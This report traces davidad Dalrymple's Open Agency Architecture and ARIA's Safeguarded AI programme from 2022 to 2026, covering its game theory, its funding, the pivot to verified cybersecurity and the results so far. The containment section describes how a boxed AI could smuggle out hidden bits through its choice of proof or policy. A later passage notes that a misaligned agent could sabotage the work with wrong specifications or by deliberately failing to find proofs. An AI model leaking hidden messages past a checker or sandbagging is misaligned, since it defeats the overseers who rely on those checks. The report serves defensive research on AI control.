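Dalrymple later gave more concrete examples in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. He describes a powerful AI system that stays in containment and designs many special-purpose systems, each with its own guarantee. Some would mainly earn money or improve health, for instance by finding new battery materials or by running the bioreactors that produce antibody drugs, which biologists with PhDs now have to supervise. Others would make the world harder to attack, so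 that a rogue AI that appeared later would have fewer ways to do harm. For example, automated factories could make monitors that look for new pathogens on every airliner, and verified software and hardware would have no bugs for an attacker to exploit.

This is much easier to specify than one policy for the whole world, but it is still unclear when the job would be finished. Dalrymple's essay lists several other routes to catastrophe. AI systems might gradually acquire nearly all means of production through individually innocent deals, persuade people to adopt alien goals, or lead rival armies to strike first. Pathogen monitors and secure code would do little to prevent any of these. The 2024 thesis requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", and gives no figure or way to measure it.

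### Why rivals might agree to wait

A coalition that uses its most capable AI only inside verified systems gives up income and could lose to a rival that doesn't wait. Dalrymple hoped to persuade scientists around the world that the verified path is technically feasible, that it could eventually defend people well enough against rogue AI, that this would take less than 15 years, and that the path would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Rivals could then agree to follow the path, and none of them would gain by leaving it, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

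In an appendix, he supports this with a game between two players, which could be laboratories or countries. Each chooses either the safe path or mainstream AI. Payoffs run from 0, for an accident that is equally bad for everyone, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well. He assumes that:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and the safe path a 0.6% chance.
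- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A player on the safe path has only a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival.
- If a mainstream player wins without an accident, the loser gets 0.1. A winner on the safe path shares the benefits, so the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.

The safe path costs something only while it lasts. Suppose it takes T years and yields a fraction α₀ of the value of mainstream AI during that time. Its total value, as a fraction of mainstream AI's, is then:

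α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, because Dalrymple discounts future income at the US central bank's interest rate at the time, 5.33% a year. In his main example, the path takes ten years and yields 16.9%. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, α is about 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or 0.66. The table shows what a player can then expect.

| | Rival chooses the safe path | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
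| Player chooses the safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player that breaks away from the safe path while the other stays has an expected payoff of 0.51. It wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. The rest comes from the few cases where its rival wins and shares the benefits. Neither player gains by breaking away alone, because each gets 0.66 if both stay.

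However, a race is also an equilibrium, because a player that stopped racing while its rival continued would see its payoff fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Dalrymple told the podcast host that the situation might become a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, the safe path is the better choice for a player only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will choose it too. The game therefore shows how an agreement could last, but not how the players would reach one.

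### The assumption that carries the result

The result depends mostly on the 50% accident risk. Here are the payoffs in the same example when only that number changes:

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Both on the safe path | Breaking away from the safe path | Both in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 34% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 8% | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

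If the probability of an accident is below about 34%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better with mainstream AI whatever the other chooses, even though both would be better off on the safe path than in a race. Dalrymple charts this change himself. He chose 50% as the "minimally confident" value rather than estimating it from evidence. If nobody knows whether an accident will happen, a guess of 50% minimizes the largest possible error. That is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but a laboratory that thinks it knows more will use its own estimate.

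Most of the other assumptions matter less. The safe path's accident risk could be as high as 24%, forty times Dalrymple's figure, before players would do better by breaking away. Income along the way also makes little difference. With no income, the safe path would be an equilibrium if it took up to 13 years, and an income of 5% extends this only to just over 14. A 15-year path would need an income of almost 9%, so Dalrymple's two limits are slightly too loose when both apply at once. The discount rate matters more. If players discounted the future by only 1% a year, the ten-year path would be stable at any accident risk above about 9%.

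Dalrymple has since become much less worried about mainstream AI. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue between Vals and davidad, he says AI development will probably lead by default to systems that could themselves end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He thinks language models learn a fairly good idea of goodness from human writing before developers train them to pursue goals. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8% and still calls it unacceptable.

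If both players in his game put the accident risk at 8%, each would break away, even with a discount rate of 1%. His new figure may not measure exactly the accident risk in the game. But a company can still find a risk worth taking when it is unacceptable for the world, so his new view gives rivals less reason to join the plan.

Real races also have more than two players. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 59%.

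### The 2023 roadmap

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation contains a schedule for getting from research to an international project, on the assumption that everything goes as fast as possible. One of the two reviewed its progress about two years later. The four stages were:

1. Early research, in the third quarter of 2023. This included the meta-ontology, AI heuristics for solvers and the toy Super Mario world. The reviewer found that mathematicians were still working on the first and that nobody had done the other two. A former student of Kosoy commented that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.
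2. First projects inside AI companies, in the last quarter of 2023. The reviewer thought that this stage had lost its purpose once ARIA was paying for the work.
3. A formal arrangement in which laboratories agree to invest more in OAA, in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest. Dalrymple called this "the critical thing". It would require introductions to chief executives, respected supporters inside the laboratories and a public statement by famous researchers.
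4. An international consortium to build OAA, by 2029, with planning to begin in 2024. Dalrymple chose the date so that people who want faster progress would not experience the project as a slowdown.

The reviewer considered the third stage almost complete, because Dalrymple had obtained $74 million over four years and published a joint paper with well-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio. This seems too generous, since public money and a joint paper don't oblige any laboratory to do anything, and no arrangement like the one in the roadmap appears to exist as of October 2026. There is no consortium either, and the reviewer found international coordination an even bigger obstacle than expected. ARIA's programme will end in 2027, before the deadline for either stage.

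Dalrymple expected cooperation because he thought that different laboratories would be good at different parts of OAA, so each could contribute something, as countries do to the International Space Station. A plan that depends on tuning one AI model would be more likely to produce a single, secretive project.

### The cost of waiting

Kolly and Segerie expect that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing power. The reviewer who doubted anyone could verify a robot factory also doubted that the plan was politically feasible, even if all the technical parts worked. A commenter on the 2024 thesis called its 5% target a "95% safety tax" and did not think the remaining 5% would attract enough people.

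The tax is less than 83%, because the 5% applies only until the acute risk period ends. In Dalrymple's main example, players on the safe path lose about a third of the total value. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he says that nobody would give up the prospect of 10% annual growth entirely, but that waiting becomes viable if verified systems cover 15% of the economy. In his game, however, an income of 15% lengthens the time players would wait by less than four years. This money may matter more in real politics, because shareholders and voters notice income today more readily than a lower chance of disaster.

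### Using dangerous systems to build a safe one

Kolly and Segerie warn that, because the modellers have to be close to general human ability, the plan could fail quickly if someone developed general AI sooner than expected or if one major laboratory refused to wait. They thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to use AI systems for alignment research, might be more realistic because it needed less capable systems.

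Dalrymple is more optimistic about what weaker systems can do. He and the reviewer disagreed about whether AI systems from before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. If he is right, such systems could do much of the modelling before anyone builds more dangerous ones.

He accepts, though, that ending the acute risk period takes dangerous capabilities. He places this work in a "critical period", when AI systems are too powerful to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but not so powerful that nobody could contain them. People would use such a system as follows:

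1. They run it on verified hardware, under a verified operating system that controls what information gets in or out.
2. They give it a formal problem that has exactly one best solution.
3. The system finds the solution and a proof that it is correct and unique.
4. A checker inside the container tests the proof. If the proof passes, the solution comes out, but the proof does not, because there are many ways to write a proof and the system could hide a message in its choice.

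Uniqueness matters for a similar reason. If 1,024 policies were equally acceptable, the system could send ten bits of information by choosing among them, but it can't send any this way if only one is acceptable. Real problems rarely have a single best answer, so Dalrymple would accept something close to uniqueness, with a bound on how much information can escape. He says the scheme is still mostly theoretical.

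Timing is a more serious problem. Dalrymple's middle estimate is that the critical period would last six or seven years at the default pace of development, but his game allows ten years for the safe path. An agreement could lengthen the period, and he argues that rivals might hold off for about 12 years. But they would have to agree before they knew whether the method worked, or else spend much of the period finding out. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann says that frontier AI has advanced faster than Dalrymple's programme expected in 2024, which leaves less time to reach an agreement or test the method.

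### Does the plan avoid the central problem?

Dalrymple says he would not object to the claim that OAA would "route around the central problem", if that problem is building a system to which humanity could happily defer for ever. The commenter who saw the danger in the modelling thought this definition too ambitious, and warned that proposals like OAA risk becoming a shell game, in which the source of the system's power over the world always seems to be in some other part.

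Since the planner has to prove that its policy meets the specification, most of the difficulty is in writing the model and the specification. People write both with the help of AI systems no smarter than they are.

Persuasion is a hard case for anyone writing a specification. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asked how a specification could rule out AI systems that drive everyone effectively insane with manipulative ideas. The commenter suggested that people might first need a complete account of human values to tell a manipulative argument from a good one. Dalrymple replied that people would already have settled the questions of value with weaker assistants. The superintelligent system would then argue only that a certain policy meets the specification, and never about values.

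Dalrymple would also make the world model highly uncertain about how people behave, so that the planner could not find propaganda that reliably works. But someone could misuse the method by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language. The commenter still objected that everything an AI system does affects people somehow, and that it was unclear how the system could achieve its goals while leaving people alone.

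OAA replaces the problem of making an AI want good things with the problem of describing the world and its dangers well enough. This is an improvement in one respect, because people can read and argue about a specification but can't read a network's goals. However, the new problem is not clearly easier when the system has to influence the whole world. A narrower system, such as one that designs pathogen monitors, depends much less on a complete description.

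### Enforcement and the prospects for agreement

Someone outside the coalition could build an unsafe superintelligence first, or steal one from a member. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes an effectively global limit on the computing power anyone may use for AI, with monitoring to enforce it. He argues that governments could control large amounts of computing hardware as they control highly dangerous substances. He wants countries to negotiate what the deployed system should aim for, but he doesn't want a world government.

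In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple describes a shared platform on which rivals could check certificates for each other's AI systems, perhaps with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else about them. The certificates would show that a declared system follows the agreed rules, but inspectors would still have to track hardware to check that a laboratory has no undeclared systems. Hardware limits also weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, about a thousandth of the original amount would be enough after ten years.

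Imperfect enforcement could be enough to deter players from breaking away. Suppose that both players in the game put the accident risk at 20%, so that breaking away has an expected payoff of 0.79. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of catching a player that broke away, and a caught player got nothing, that payoff would fall to 0.63, slightly less than the player would get by staying. But countries would first have to agree on inspections, which is the sort of political victory that Dalrymple's test was meant to make unnecessary.

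In May 2026, Ammann turned the programme towards making society more resilient because she doubted that countries would agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow, in which an AI system may act only with a checked proof. Some later events are more encouraging. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the US president on internal controls and external auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

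None of this commits anyone to using powerful AI only inside verified systems, and the companies can abandon a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive. Such promises may make each company more confident that the others will hold back, but they barely change what a company could gain by breaking its promise. Ammann's judgement about the gatekeeper workflow therefore still seems right, even though an agreement to slow down looks more plausible than it did in May.

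## From the 2022 sketch to the ARIA programme

The programme Ammann runs in 2026 looks very different from the 2022 post for two reasons. She has doubts about an international agreement, and AI progressed so quickly that it overtook part of the plan before anyone had built it.

ARIA is a public agency that backs research it considers unlikely to happen without its help. It gave Dalrymple's programme £59m, and work began in mid-2024, a few months after he published the first version of his thesis.

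### The gatekeeper and its three technical areas

In the thesis, Dalrymple kept the modelling and proofs from the 2022 sketch but applied them to one task at a time. He called the workflow a gatekeeper. Developers would adapt copies of an existing frontier model for different jobs. Some copies would help experts write the world model and the specification, and another would search for proofs. A further copy would become the controller after training that made it easier to verify, for instance by removing parts of the network that contributed little. The controller would be deployed only if the proof checker accepted its certificate.

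He organised the programme around three objections that he expected from sceptics, with a technical area to answer each:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The first area, Scaffolding, would answer this with a tool that power engineers or epidemiologists could use without being mathematicians, along with a proof language and a checker.
- Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would cost too much to be competitive. The second area, Machine Learning, would train a controller for some important complex system. In simulation, it would have to perform better and withstand shocks better than controllers without a proof.
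- Even if such systems existed, everyone would use mainstream AI instead. The third area, Applications, would get an organisation to keep a verified system in everyday use.

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He thought success in any one of the three areas would be valuable, and that success in all of them would reveal a workable path to safe transformative AI.

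Work in the Scaffolding area would be open source, partly so that rivals could one day use it to check each other's AI systems. Work in the Machine Learning area would take place in a secure environment, because a method for making AI systems meet any specification would also make them meet a harmful one. ARIA therefore planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation with strong security. Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to make the organisation's decisions about releases, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

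### *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and Yoshua Bengio

In May 2024, Dalrymple published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with many other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ammann. The paper defines a family of methods. Each method needs a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the model.

Each of these parts can be more or less rigorous, so the paper grades them separately. On the scale for world models, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks above a black-box simulator, as does one verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from none at all to a complete account of what people want. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to formal proof.

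The town's battery would score high on verification, because policy B has a barrier certificate that a program can check. It would score reasonably well on the world model, which the engineers have read in full, and much lower on the specification, which covers little besides outages at the hospital. A high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another, since even a valid proof gives little assurance if the model is wrong.

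The definition also separated the method from Dalrymple's strategy. A medical device or a piece of network software could meet the definition without stakeholder bargaining, a time limit or a plan to end the acute risk period. People who doubted the rest of OAA could therefore support the method more easily.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, joined the programme as its scientific director that August. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), his "Cautious Scientist AI" research had the similar aim of finding efficient ways to give strong guarantees that an AI system won't take harmful actions. He was to advise on the whole programme but concentrate on Machine Learning and Applications. ARIA later cancelled Machine Learning and redirected Applications.

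### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

According to its list of past calls, ARIA had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for the £18m. Applications were about to close when Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple agreed quickly, and so did the chief executive.

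In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He was responding to a trend over four or five models, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, confirmed it. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to produce would arrive soon anyway. If so, the award no longer met ARIA's condition of funding only what is unlikely to happen without it.

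This reasoning is stronger for some of the cancelled work than for the rest. AI companies have strong reasons to build models that are good at mathematics and programming, so ARIA didn't need to pay for better proof search or for help with writing formal models. But the award would also have paid for research on training controllers that are easy to verify, which companies have less reason to do, especially if such controllers perform somewhat worse. METR's measurements of software tasks provide little evidence about whether companies will do this research. Dalrymple said only that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default.

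ARIA gave a second reason in early 2026, when it dropped the full-scale phase of Applications for physical systems. That phase was originally meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense only if companies might keep their most dangerous models from the public, a hypothesis ARIA now considered false. A gatekeeper protects people from the AI systems behind it, but not from a model that an attacker can use freely. If such models are available, protecting their potential targets becomes more urgent.

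Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where more and more people can use AI to attack them. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools, which would make the models better at using them. A model can learn to pass a list of tests without writing correct code, but it's much harder to cheat a proof checker, which requires the code to be right in every case.

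Dalrymple's position changed a lot after 2024. That year, he wanted the machine-learning techniques kept secret to prevent misuse, although the tools themselves were always going to be public. He later wanted the leading companies to get better at using the tools as soon as possible.

### A new director and a new thesis

Between that interview and May 2026, Dalrymple stepped down as director and became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA presented this as his own decision, made once he had launched the programme and established its technical foundations, and gave no other reason. His successor, Ammann, had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it with him. The contracts of the teams working on tools did not change.

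The aim did change. Dalrymple had hoped to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann aims for societal resilience, which means making the systems that people depend on harder to break, regardless of who attacks them or what AI they use. This requires much less agreement, because a water company can install verified software even if every AI laboratory carries on as before.

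The programme now has two technical areas, Tooling and Applications. Tooling received the £18m, and by May 2026 Ammann had allocated all its funds. It covers theory, software, ways for people and AI systems to work together, and the social questions of whose preferences count and who governs the results. Applications begins with cybersecurity and may later return to physical systems such as energy grids. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to put its tools to their most important uses after that.

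Most proof software was designed for human mathematicians, but Ammann wants tools for large numbers of AI agents. Each agent would work on its own copy of a model and share its changes later, so many could try different proofs without waiting for each other. The proof checker would run in parallel, perhaps on the same machines as the language models, and agents would find out quickly whether a step was valid.

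The agents would not have to be trustworthy, since the checker would catch any false proof. But Ammann concedes that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and she is unsure whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A misaligned agent could undermine the work by writing a subtly wrong specification or deliberately failing to find a proof.

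### What happened to each component

The table follows the main parts of the 2022 proposal into the two theses.

| Component in 2022 | Thesis of 2024 | Thesis of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global world model | Narrowed to a model for each application, which people could join to others | Narrowed further, with software and hardware first |
| AI modellers working with experts | Kept | Kept, but with general-purpose AI models |
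| Version control for models and wishes | Kept | Kept, and extended to proofs |
| Credal sets | Kept, as part of a more general treatment of uncertainty | Kept in the theory, though the first security projects may hardly need them |
| Elicitors | Kept | Kept |
| Bargaining | Kept, to help groups choose between goals | Narrowed to a research topic within Tooling |
| Stakeholder vote before deployment | Kept, as a decision on every new deployment | Narrowed to research on deliberation and accountability |
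| Training policies inside the world model | Narrowed to a controller for one application | Dropped as a separate technical area |
| Proofs about policies | Kept, with many more kinds of certificate | Kept, and extended to ordinary software |
| Ensemble that estimates the state of the world | Narrowed to monitoring, with a backup controller | Narrowed in the same way |
| Time limits on policies | Dropped as a requirement | Dropped |
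| Top-level policy | Dropped in favour of separate controllers | Dropped |

The tools for describing and checking a system survived best. In 2024, well before the pivot, Dalrymple removed the parts that would have made OAA a single powerful agent acting for a coalition. Removing the top-level policy also reduced the need for a time limit to prevent that policy from locking in the future.

An end date would still be useful for a more modest system. Policy B may run for only 16 days because its risks add up and the town changes, and neither reason depends on how powerful the controller is. A team that verified a grid controller under either thesis could set an end date, but the programme's main aims don't require one.

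Bargaining and credal sets are also less necessary than before. Stakeholders don't have to negotiate over whether a firewall should keep attackers out. Its engineers don't need a range of probabilities for malicious messages, because they can try to prove that the firewall handles every possible message correctly.

### What HACMS showed

The best evidence for the new focus comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the pivot.

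HACMS teams wrote flight-control software and formally verified important parts of it. Expert attackers then tried to break in and failed, even when the software ran on a helicopter that carries a crew. One verified component was the seL4 kernel, which keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one can't use it to take over the others.

This supports the change of direction in two ways. It shows that a proof can remain useful on a real machine under deliberate attack, a much harsher test than wind or a slippery floor. It also concerns systems that people can model almost completely. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals of 20 May 2026 uses the term "pure cyber" for attacks that consist only of sending bits to a computer. The computer's possible responses are limited, and people can in principle describe them all. If engineers prove that none of these responses breaks the specification,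 attackers cannot break it by sending bits.

The limits on policy B are useless if an attacker can send commands to the battery's controller over the internet. A verified firewall could block those commands, and the town could benefit from one without settling whether surges come on 1% of days or 10%.

The call covers only "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick an employee into revealing a password, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or pick up signals from the hardware. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of attacks, so even flawless proofs would leave most of the damage. ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the rest.

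The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it requires. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. In practice it would take more, because the work per line has tended to grow with the size of the system.

AI may now be changing this. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, from which existing language models had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. These results are encouraging, but the models were given the specifications, which someone would have to write for a real system.

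In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann gives an example of why that matters. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The result is impressive, but an attacker would probably send a malformed file that no compressor had produced. The theorem doesn't cover such files, so the team would need another one for them.

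HACMS is therefore good evidence that verified software works, but not that OAA as a whole would. The project did not involve modelling an economy, working out what the public wanted or verifying a learned policy more capable than its designers.

### What has happened since May 2026

ARIA's call offered £20m to two kinds of team. Three to six "blue teams" would each receive about £2.5m to £3.5m to build and verify security software fit for everyday use. An independent "red team" would receive £2m to £3m to attack everything the blue teams built. The call closed on 1 July, and projects were due to start on 1 September and run until the end of November 2027.

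The projects run in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. A red team, which can watch this work throughout, then has a week to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees with ARIA on a more ambitious target.

In 2024, Dalrymple criticised reliance on red-teaming because, like other testing, it can't cover every case. In the new arrangement, the proof is supposed to cover every case within the specification, and the red team looks for attacks that the specification, the assumptions or the unverified parts of the system leave open. This combination is sensible, and it would have been just as useful for the physical projects that ARIA dropped.

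ARIA has since announced eight projects with a total of £22m, slightly more projects and money than it had planned. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android phones and other devices. It expected a typical blue team to have only two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Over eight cycles that would be up to £1.6m, about half of a typical grant, so ARIA's plan depends heavily on computers being able to do work that once took proof engineers decades.

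There are no results yet. A project that started on 1 September would face its first attack in mid-October. ARIA reopened the call for more blue teams on 4 September. Decisions are due on 30 November, but a team that starts after that will have less than a year.

### Results against the original targets

The programme has produced theory, some software and detailed studies of what users need, but it has not met any of its main 2024 targets.

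| Target in 2024 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can build models and specifications | ARIA is still building and testing the toolkit |
| A learned controller with proven limits that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled with the machine-learning award |
| A verified AI system in everyday use by an organisation | Early projects studied users' needs, but ARIA dropped the full-scale phase for physical systems |
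| A demonstration in a field worth billions of pounds | Replaced by the cybersecurity projects, which have only just begun |

The programme funded 22 projects in theory alone. ARIA wanted them to jointly produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, leads one project. Other leaders include Abate and Giacobbe, who work on learned certificates, and Staton, whose language IMP computes bounds when some probabilities are unknown. IMP is one of the clearest examples of this kind of theory leading to software that people can run.

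A year after the first thesis, the programme sought teams of software developers to build the platform and its user interface. The £14.2m call ran from February to April 2025. On its main page, ARIA singles out one application project, HASH's work on medicine supply, which has not yet produced a verified controller.

Two of the four targets were cancelled or replaced rather than missed, and the programme has more than a year left. Still, it does not seem to have tested the gatekeeper workflow, since no team appears to have taken even a small task all the way from a conversation with stakeholders to a verified policy running on a real system.

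### Did the mathematics come too early?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote the 2023 explanation of OAA, objected to this order of work when he reviewed the explanation about two years later. His main reservation was the lack of prototypes, such as the toy version of Super Mario that he and Kolly had proposed.

The programme's history largely supports him. ARIA funded theory first, then cancelled or dropped the two phases in which teams would have combined the parts into a working system. If Dalrymple had started with a crude version of the whole procedure, he would at least have had something to demonstrate by then, and perhaps a better idea of which part needed £18m in funding.

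Because readers of his first draft worried whether the method would apply to real problems, he moved the first call for applications from last place to second. But that call funded preparatory studies rather than prototypes of the workflow.

There is also a good argument for doing some of the mathematics first. Before Liell-Cock and Staton solved the problem of the coin and the switch, a large prototype could have produced meaningless bounds without anyone noticing. They published their solution the year after participants in Dalrymple's programme raised the problem, which is fairly quick for this kind of research.

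But this argument doesn't apply to small prototypes. The town battery example needs only one range of probabilities, three policies and some multiplication. A few researchers could probably have built a richer version in 2023, with a small neural network as the controller and simulated weather and prices. They could probably have avoided the problem of order by checking each probability in the range separately.

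Such a prototype would have revealed little about whether proofs can scale to a national grid, but researchers could have used it, without a meta-ontology, to test the steps that depend on people. They could have planted the heatwave error in the model and counted how many experts found it. They could also have checked whether an elicitor's questions led anyone to mention the patient on a ventilator, or whether the planner exploited a gap that the modellers had left on purpose.

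Super Mario was perhaps a poor choice. Its rules are fixed and known, so researchers would have to add the Knightian uncertainty artificially, and the game has no stakeholders with conflicting wishes. The fact that nobody built this toy example is therefore weak evidence against the approach. It is more worrying that nobody seems to have published a better one in almost four years.

The cybersecurity projects do follow the order Segerie wanted, since each team must build something and let others attack it within eight weeks. If they succeed, they will show that AI systems can make proofs about important software much cheaper. They won't show whether people can check a model of the physical world, agree on what to forbid, or trust a learned policy to act in that world. His criticism therefore still applies to most of what was distinctive about OAA.
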